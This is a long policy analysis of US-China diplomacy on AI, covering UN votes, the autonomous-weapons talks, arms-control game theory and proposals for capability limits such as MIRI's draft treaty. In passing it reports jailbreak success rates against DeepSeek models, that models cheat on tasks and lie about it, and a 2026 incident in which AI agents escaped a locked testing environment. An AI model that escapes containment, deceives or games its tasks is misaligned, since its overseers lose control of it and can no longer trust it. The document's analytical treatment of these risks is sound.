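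The United States voted for the resolution that year but against its 2025 successor, which asked for three days of informal talks in Geneva. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution in December by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China is not listed as opposing or abstaining in either year, so it almost certainly voted in favour both times.

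China was more cautious about a second resolution, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. These are the systems that detect an attack, carry information to leaders and transmit their orders. Mexico proposed the resolution, and its delegate stressed that the text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

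The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the text or abstained, so China, which is not on the list of opponents, must have abstained.

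In 2025, a year after the Lima statement, neither government voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear weapons. The resolution takes note of the Lima statement but asks for more. It covers whole command systems and invites states to report on the measures they take. It also stresses an "urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which would give states without nuclear weapons a say in how the nuclear powers run their forces (UN General Assembly, 2025).

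Mexico had already softened the text to win over the nuclear powers. Egypt regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that those powers still did not support it, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan, an American ally without nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted more balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text said too little about what human control means for nuclear weapons. When the United States explained its nuclear votes, it referred delegates to a joint statement with Britain and France and did not mention the resolution. All three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they probably did not object to the principle itself. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, counts the divide between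 nuclear and non-nuclear states among the main limits on the resolution, alongside rivalry and uneven commitments. Washington and Beijing were on the same side of that divide on this question.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The United States and China are among its 128 parties, all of which must agree by consensus on any decision.

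China has said since 2018 that it would accept a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not cover developing them, and China defines them very narrowly. A weapon qualifies only if it is lethal, acts without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its own functions beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a drone that chooses its own targets but can be shut off after launch.

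China has stayed cautious in UN votes on lethal autonomous weapons. It abstained in November 2023, when the First Committee approved its first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), and again in the General Assembly in December 2025. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one, which encouraged the convention's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

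AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in early September that a draft was ready before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The Greek site InfoCom reported that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal sessions and that delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

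The parties agreed that a group of government experts would develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement" and reports her saying that a binding treaty was still possible. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the effort had "run aground". Nakamitsu is right that the parties moved from discussing an instrument to drafting one. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the states most likely to use these weapons have not accepted any restriction.

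The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on developing and using other autonomous weapons. These rules would limit what armies may build as well as how they fight, but would not restrict general AI models.

### The APEC text of November 2026

China hosted the leaders of the 21 APEC economies in Shenzhen in November 2026 and hoped to make AI regulation one of the main subjects, but the leaders' text, the "Shenzhen Outlook", contains little on it. In the text, the leaders commend APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", including its AI initiative, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). The leaders adopted that initiative, which runs from 2026 to 2030, in South Korea in 2025. The Russian magazine Profile reports that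 they also approved a separate statement on technology and employment and warned of data leaks, online fraud and the illegal use of AI.

City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), a Chinese report, presents the Shenzhen Outlook as a four-year roadmap that includes AI governance, but notes that it is voluntary and non-binding. Trump opposes "globalist" regulation, but the United States joined the consensus because the text contained nothing for him to oppose.

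### Do both governments avoid only the texts that constrain them?

A simple account of this record is that both governments sign general principles and refuse anything that restricts their armed forces. The table compares that account with the main texts.

| Text | United States | China | What it asks of armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Nothing |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | General principles |
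| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Voluntary practices |
| Two UN resolutions on civilian AI, 2024 | Supported both | Supported both | Nothing |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Voluntary practices, including nuclear control |
| UN resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | For, then against | For both times | Discussion |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Nothing |
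| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Human control of whole command systems |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Voluntary practices |
| UN vote on the scientific panel, 2026 | Against | For | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing |

The account fits China fairly well. Beijing supports civilian texts and calls for discussion but avoids specific military commitments. This fits its support for the 2025 resolution on military AI, which only called for further talks. The Seoul ministers' statement is an exception, because China did not join it even though it was about civilian models. Perhaps China disliked the thresholds, or perhaps it preferred not to join a text shaped mainly by the United States and its allies. China refused the American declaration but accepted most UN texts, which supports the second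 explanation but does not rule out the first.

The account fits the United States badly. Under Biden, the United States endorsed detailed military principles, wrote some of its own and voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Under Trump, it has refused texts that place no obligations on its armed forces, such as the Paris statement and the list of panel members. The change of president explains these votes better than the content of the texts. Trump's officials object to anything that could grow into international supervision of AI, even when the first step is a report or a three-day meeting. They have accepted some multilateral work on digital security. According to the United States' *Explanation of vote*, in the same 2025 session the country joined the consensus on a resolution about the security of information technology, while insisting that the UN keep the costs down.

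The Lima statement is the clearest exception for both countries, since it affirms the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But they made it in a bilateral meeting, where they controlled the wording.

### When more states make agreement easier

A large forum lets both governments accept a text without appearing to give way to each other, as they did at Bletchley, where they and 26 other countries accepted a British text. Middle powers can write the first draft, so neither side has to accept one written by the other. A rule adopted by many states also has more legitimacy than one made by the two strongest, which matters to Beijing because it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Deciding by consensus can help as well. In Geneva in November 2026, the United States could let the experts continue their work without having to vote for a treaty it opposed.

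But every extra state brings its own aims. Mexico presented its nuclear resolution as a step towards the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that no nuclear power is ready to act on. The United States and China could leave that goal out in Lima, where they were the only two parties. A recorded vote also makes governments take sides in public, and they may then divide over the sponsor as much as the content, as they did over the Russian draft. In October 2025 China's disarmament ambassador was already warning of "bloc confrontation" in cyberspace and complaining that a "certain country" used cybersecurity to suppress others (Shen, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*). Disputes involving other countries can also get in the way. RSIS partly blames the poor result in A Coruña on the dispute between the United States and Europe over Greenland.

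The consensus rule that let Washington accept the Geneva mandate also gave Russia the power to hold up the conference. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. States that want a treaty could then write a stronger one, but the United States, Russia and China could decline to join. Without them, it would bind few of the armies that are building autonomous weapons.

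## The case for agreeing narrow rules first

Most of what Washington and Beijing have accepted on AI, alone or with other countries, consists of general principles and rules of conduct. Supporters of narrow rules want the two governments to continue this way, agreeing on rules for warnings, forbidden uses and human control first and taking up limits on capability later, if at all. They argue that rivals can accept such rules without trusting each other or ceasing to compete.

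### Collaboration between enemies

The idea comes from nuclear strategy. In a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus*, the American economist Schelling (2005) complained that people had confined their thinking about nuclear danger to disarmament. He wanted to open up "the entire area of military collaboration with potential enemies", meaning steps that make war less likely or less violent. One example was protection against surprise attack. If each side can show that it isn't about to strike, neither has to strike first out of fear, and both keep their weapons. Schelling saw no conflict between helping an enemy in this way and looking after one's own defence.

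In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to lower the cost of preparing for it. Smaller arsenals might or might not serve those aims. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period in the journal *Operations Research*, uses game theory to argue that enemies can find arrangements that leave both better off, because even in war one side's loss is not exactly the other's gain.

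### Sharing methods and keeping back findings

Knight and Singer (2026) applied this thinking to AI in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in April, a month before Trump's visit to Beijing. They want American and Chinese experts to compare ways of testing models and building safeguards, without a treaty or pact, while their countries compete as hard as before.

An unsafe Chinese model can harm Americans, since anyone can use it to plan an attack. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which R1-0528, an earlier DeepSeek model, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard methods of getting round safety controls drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems. These figures are for older models, but they are a reason Washington might want a competitor's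 products to be safer.

Knight and Singer propose that the two sides discuss how to look for dangers but not share what they find. The two sides could compare ways of organising red teams, the groups that attack a model's safety controls to expose weak points. They could also discuss how to run laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds faster than published literature does, using harmless experiments in place of dangerous ones. Each side would keep secret the tricks that make models misbehave and the biological knowledge that makes a model unsafe. Knight and Singer would allow talk about filters and usage restrictions outside the model, but not about safeguards that require access to its inner workings.

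This division is hard to keep because a good description of a testing method also shows readers where to look for weaknesses. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises a similar concern. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and RAND thinks it may again be in US interests to make a competitor safer. But it warns that help with safety must not also help China advance. This is harder to ensure with AI than with locks, which are separate devices, because methods for making an AI model follow instructions reliably can also make it more useful.

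Knight and Singer also want a "narrow, stable conversation" kept apart from the ups and downs of the wider relationship. They say the Geneva talks failed because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. Contrary to their advice, the September arrangement put AI under the two men who run the trade talks.

As evidence that Beijing will adopt outside safety standards, they point to the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and required central approval for human gene-editing research. The case is encouraging, but China changed its own law without a bilateral agreement. It fits what Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and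 China*, calls "AI safety in parallel" at least as well as it fits a plan for joint work.

### Neither side loses its place

A rule of conduct, such as a requirement that both countries report dangerous incidents, would leave the country with the better models roughly as far ahead as before. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls reciprocal warning a weaker bargain than a capability cap, but one that lets development continue and makes surprises less harmful. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said in an AFP report published by The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. Trump would presumably have less room if the talks put that lead at risk.

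A limit on AI capability would either change which country leads or lock in the current order. An equal ceiling on compute would constrain American companies first and let Chinese companies catch up. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, and Beijing has no reason to accept that. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, says China's "net advantage" lies in slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. But China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American executives' calls for a general slowdown as fear-mongering, which it would have had little reason to do if a slowdown clearly favoured China. Beijing may expect that Washington would write the terms, or it may value the technology more than a chance to catch up.

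Rules of conduct can also favor one side. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written before the Beijing summit, proposes that both countries promise not to target each other's civilian infrastructure. The side with the better AI for finding software flaws would give up more by making that promise. The claim that neither side loses its place in the competition is strongest for rules on warnings and human control.

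### Breaking the rule gains little

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why states that want peace may still arm against each other. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond with similar steps. He compared the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, every hunter most wants to catch the stag with the others, and leaves to chase a rabbit only for fear that someone else will leave first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. Both cheat if they play only once, but cooperation becomes possible if they play repeatedly with no known end, because each can punish the other later.

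Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely in both games when the players gain more from it, lose more from its collapse, or have better reason to expect it of each other. It also helps if cheating brings smaller gains and being cheated does less harm. He thought the security dilemma came mainly from the fear of being cheated. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before it acts. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed their country was in that position. The programme's supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

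A warning rule differs from a cap on AI in the same way. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would lose time to prepare and would trust the channel less, but it would be as strong as before. Under a cap, the United States might fall behind permanently if China secretly trained a far more capable model while American laboratories complied.

A country can also gain very little by breaking a rule of conduct. In November 2023 Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told the military news site Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" not to let AI control nuclear weapons. He called such an agreement the "lowest-hanging fruit". Biden and Xi reached one in Lima a year later.

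Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, goes further in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. He argues that a channel for incidents involving AI in military command systems would be self-enforcing, because both countries are vulnerable to a mistake. That is too strong, because a government would still have a small incentive to break the rule. If its system caused an accident, it might hide the fact out of embarrassment or fear of blame, even if silence made a misunderstanding more likely.

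### Many breaches show without inspection

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of everything it produced. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to arm less and share the savings because inspectors would learn too much. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete, since a state could prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. Inspections must show that a state is complying without giving its rival a military advantage. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides will not make a deal.

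Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. They first consider a deal without inspectors, in which the watching state relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In simplified notation, such a deal is possible when

d × [a + q(1 − a)] × S ≥ d × a × G − c

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses that reward if its secret programme succeeds and becomes known, with probability a in each period, or if the other side detects the programme before it succeeds, with probability q. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. G is the advantage of having the new weapons over being caught and punished, and c is the cost of building them. The factor d is less than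 one because governments value the future less than the present.

Inspections help a state detect cheating, but they may also help it win a war. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a capability limit would be possible however much that state wanted to cheat. The limit becomes impossible when the inspections it needs would reveal too much other information.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even after it had ended its weapons programmes, because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The most successful limits between the wars covered large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered arms that each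 side could monitor by itself. These three cases can't settle the matter for AI, but Coe and Vaynman also make a comparison that is directly relevant to it. They argue that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

AI, like cyber weapons, is hard to monitor. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that governments can count missiles and warheads but would struggle to discern everything an algorithm can do, and that the same model may serve science and warfare. Large training runs need big data centres, which are visible. But according to Daley, an inspector confirming the size of a run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national security work. Better technology may not solve this problem and can sometimes make a deal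 harder, because, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) shows, information used to monitor an agreement can also bring a military advantage.

Some breaches of a rule of conduct come to light without any inspection. If one side fails to give a required warning, the other will find out once the incident is public. A country whose power grid fails under a forbidden attack will notice, though it may not know who was responsible. Other breaches stay hidden. Neither side can check the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons, because no foreigner can see whether a person or a machine made a decision inside a command post. The commitment is strong because neither side is tempted to break it.

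Daley's own example of a warning rule would also need intrusive checks. Governments would declare every training run above a certain size in advance, and a joint secretariat would compare company records with chip inventories. Both countries could still train whatever they liked, but the rule would raise many of the same problems as a cap. Breaches are easy to see only under some rules of conduct, especially those on incidents and attacks.

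### A short text that needs no new law

A narrow agreement can also cover few enough subjects to define them. Brookings recommends that the talks cover cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. A commentary from Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, suggests starting with misuse by non-state actors, especially in cyberattacks and biology. The overlap between the American and Chinese lists is modest evidence that the two sides could agree on a text, although neither list is a government's negotiating position.

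A small agenda may also help the talks survive. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren look at earlier arrangements between the two countries, including their regular military talks on safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues last when officials meet regularly, the scope stays narrow and both sides find the meetings useful.

A capability limit needs a measure of capability, and the obvious one, training compute, becomes less reliable over time. Daley notes that more efficient methods could let a training run below the ceiling produce the kind of model the ceiling was meant to prevent. Some models also gain abilities without new training by computing for longer when they answer. The National Institute for Public Policy objects to the whole approach. It argues that governments are wrong to treat AI as a type of weapon to count and cap, because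 it is a general-purpose technology that depends on chips, factories and skilled people.

But narrow rules also need definitions. Andrade proposes that AI systems should not "iterate" on themselves without human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction or carry out autonomous cyberattacks. He leaves "iteration", "help" and "autonomous" for an American and a Chinese institute to define, and what the rules forbid would depend mostly on those definitions. Washington dropped even the simple principle of human control over nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, an American official, said at the time that this was to avoid a "stumbling block" for other countries, according to Breaking Defense.

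Finally, a president can make a narrow promise without asking Congress. Breaking Defense reported that US law arguably prevents a president from accepting binding limits on American freedom of action in AI without Congress, but Biden needed no vote for the Lima statement. Andrade says a notification channel requires only "one empowered official on each side". A capability limit, however, has to bind private companies as well as governments, and a president's promise to another country would not by itself stop an American laboratory from training a model. Even Daley's warning rule would need national laws requiring laboratories and cloud providers to keep records.

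This advantage comes largely from an agreement's legal form. A treaty on incident warnings would also need the Senate's consent, and a president could announce a cap as a political commitment if companies agreed to respect it. Wang said a non-binding text leaves "wiggle room", which makes a promise easier to make and to abandon.

### An illustrative example

A repeated game shows how the temptation to cheat interacts with the time it takes to detect it. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

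In each period, a government receives R if both sides keep an agreement. It receives T, the temptation, if it cheats and the other side hasn't noticed. It receives P once the agreement has collapsed and neither side holds back. The government values each period at a fraction d of the one before. The other side discovers the cheating after k periods and never cooperates again. A government that keeps the agreement therefore gets R in every period, while a cheat gets T for k periods and P from then on. If one adds up the discounted payoffs, cheating doesn't pay as long as

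d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The left side shrinks with every period of delay, and the right side grows with the temptation. Suppose that d is 0.9.

| Agreement | T | R | P | Value that d^k must reach | Longest delay at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of conduct | 3.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.09 | 22 periods |
| Capability limit | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 | 2 periods |
| Rule of conduct with a small benefit | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.67 | 3 periods |

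If a period lasts three months, the rule of conduct in the top row holds even when each side needs five and a half years to notice a breach. The capability limit holds only if each side notices a breach within six months. Keeping the limit is worth 30 in total, so a side loses by breaking it if the breach goes unnoticed for two periods (27.1) but gains if it goes unnoticed for three (34.4).

The top two rows overstate the case for the rule of conduct, because they assume that it is as beneficial as a halt in development. A hotline probably brings far less benefit. In the bottom row, the gain from cheating is the same 0.2 as in the top row, but mutual restraint is worth only 0.1 more than no agreement. The tolerable delay falls from 22 periods to 3 because a cheat has so little to lose, which means that a narrow rule needs to be useful as well as easy to keep.

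### When a cheat wins a lasting advantage

The formula assumes that a cheating country's payoff falls back to P once the other side finds out. That may be wrong for advanced AI. A country that secretly trained a much more capable model would still have it after its rival found out, and might use it to build the next one faster.

Let W stand for what the cheat receives in each period after discovery. Restraint now requires R to be at least (1 − d^k) × T + d^k × W. In the capability-limit example, restraint fails once W rises above about 2.2, even if the other side notices the cheating after a single period. If W is 3 or more, restraint fails for any delay of one period or longer, because the cheat does at least as well as an honest government in every period. Patience doesn't help in that case. It normally supports cooperation because patient players care about later punishment, but here the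 later periods are good for the cheat as well.

The threat of punishment can then deter cheating only if the other side detects it before the advantage exists. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

Belief in a lasting advantage is dangerous even if it is mistaken. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes the worst military confrontation as one in which each side thinks it will win if it moves first and lose if it is slow (quoted on the blog Isegoria, *The worst military confrontation*, 2026). His example was the mobilisation of 1914, when railways and army reserves made it dangerous for a country to stop once it had begun.

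So far, leads in AI have been short. DeepSeek, for example, quickly followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. If leads stay short, W stays low and limits on capability look less hopeless. Daley thinks a warning agreement is also most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. A country that expected a permanent lead would not want to declare its largest training runs, because the warning would help its rival respond. It could still report a malfunctioning system without giving up much.

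### Would both sides prefer a joint halt?

The argument for narrow rules assumes that each government would rather win the race than see both stop. Supporters of capability limits dispute this. If the most capable systems could escape their makers' control, winning would be worth much less than the 10 in the example. If it were worth 2 and a joint halt were worth 3, the game would be a Stag Hunt instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each government would then keep to a halt without any threat of punishment, if it was sure the other would too.

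Jervis gives an example of how analysts can miss this possibility. In 1903 a British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concluded that building was better on balance. It never mentioned the case in which neither country built, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis. An argument that starts by assuming both governments are determined to win likewise leaves out the case in which both hold back. Making that assumption can also help to make it true. Another commentary from Tsinghua CISS warns that if people see every AI advance as one side's gain and the other's loss, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult when it is most needed.

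Supporters of narrow rules can reply that such rules don't require governments to want more restraint than they already do. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in arms control generally, both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before anyone works out how to enforce it. Trump says that whoever wins the technology wins, and Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. China Books Review expects no credible conversation about fuller controls until China's capabilities are comparable to America's, and wants the two governments to agree on a few stabilising principles in the meantime. Narrow rules would also be useful in a Stag Hunt, where hunters stay at their posts only if they expect the others to stay, because small promises kept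 over several years could give them reason to expect that.

The reply is convincing about the governments of 2026, whose public statements all support it, but it is weaker as a forecast. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind their successors, which threatens any agreement but also means that a refusal need not last. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that follows a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible.

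## The case for limiting the development of more capable systems

Supporters of capability limits think narrow rules address the wrong danger. They most fear a system that nobody controls, built by people hurrying to beat a rival. An incident channel would let one government tell the other about such a system, but it would not slow the race that led to it. A promise to keep humans in command of weapons would not help either if the system could evade their control.

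### A danger that crosses borders

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out this view for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Engineers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training sets billions of internal numbers automatically, and nobody can reliably read the model's aims from those numbers or adjust them by hand to give it particular aims. Developers still can't prevent users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or prevent models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They want to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter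 than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to control it.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a minority of respondents (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming AI came to outperform people at every task.

Such an accident would hurt the country that won the race as well as the one that lost it. A commentary from the Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, points out that a catastrophic failure of control would harm members of an alliance and everyone else alike. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment. The breach of July 2026 supports him on this point. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*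 (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment. A rule about releasing models to the public would therefore not have covered them.

### When winning is no prize

If both governments believed this, they would value the possible outcomes differently. In the earlier repeated-game example, a government got 10 for racing while its rival held back, 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced. Suppose that a government gets 0 for holding back alone, and that any race, whether one country races or both do, has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that subtracts 100 from each country's payoff. These numbers are also illustrative.

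| What happens | Value if nobody can lose control | Value with a 10% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival stops | 10 | −1 |
| Both race | 1 | −9.1 |
| It stops and its rival races | 0 | −10 |

If there were no danger of catastrophe, a government would do better to race no matter what its rival did. The danger makes it best for both to stop. A government would still race if it were certain that its rival would, but it would gain very little, because the catastrophe would reach it either way. On these numbers, it should stop if it sees at least about an 18% chance that its rival will stop too. This is the Stag Hunt again, in which each side will stop if it is sure enough that the other will.

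The result depends heavily on what governments believe about the risk of catastrophe. A joint halt beats winning alone only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 6%, so a government that put it at 1% would still want to win. If a catastrophe were no worse than losing the race, the chance would have to be above 70%. Much of the dispute between supporters of narrow rules and supporters of capability limits is about how likely a catastrophe is and how much worse it would be than losing.

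A pause requires both governments to believe that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. When both players fear a catastrophe enough, both prefer to pause, though each worries that the other will cheat. In another case, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut. If the model is right, showing Beijing convincing evidence of the danger would do more to bring about a pause than tightening export controls. However, the Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the model's results depend on the values its makers assign to winning and losing.

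### MIRI's draft treaty

The plan from Scher and colleagues is among the most detailed for implementing a halt. Its main limit is on training compute, measured in FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would remain unrestricted.

This ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some models that people already use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

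States would enforce the ceiling by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory and checking how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The treaty would also ban some research, because a ceiling on compute weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too little even to trigger monitoring. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think states could verify compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

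The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could make its own checks on the other. A state that broke the rules or stayed outside them would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its project. The halt could last decades, and one possible condition for ending it is that researchers have been solving control problems for years.

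Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful technology, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the two countries stopped.

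Other drafts ask for less or leave more to later decisions. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Wasil modelled a moratorium partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. They proposed that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, which would help it keep up with improving methods. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty, under which developers of large models would submit to audits and would have to pause only if the auditors found the risk unacceptable. Such a treaty might be easier to sign, but the parties would still have to agree on what counts as unacceptable, perhaps during a crisis.

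### A ban, a request for tools and a slower pace

The Superintelligence Statement, the best-known call for a ban on superintelligence, sets no threshold or penalty and gives governments no way to recognise superintelligence before someone has built it. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports the work. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year. The statement's brevity helped people with little else in common to support it. One signer, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with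 the temporary pause that campaigners had called for in 2023.

Nine months later, people who build the most powerful models made a more limited request. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signers when it appeared in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some were chief executives or chief scientists. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow progress deliberately. They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop those means, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

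The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in the newsletter thezvi, stressed this and supported the request. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and suggested the political setting might explain it. US officials had recently shown that they could hold models back. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not limit the training of new ones.

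Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the July breach had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had set. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought the 2026 models could teach them enough to make an extra year or two worthwhile.

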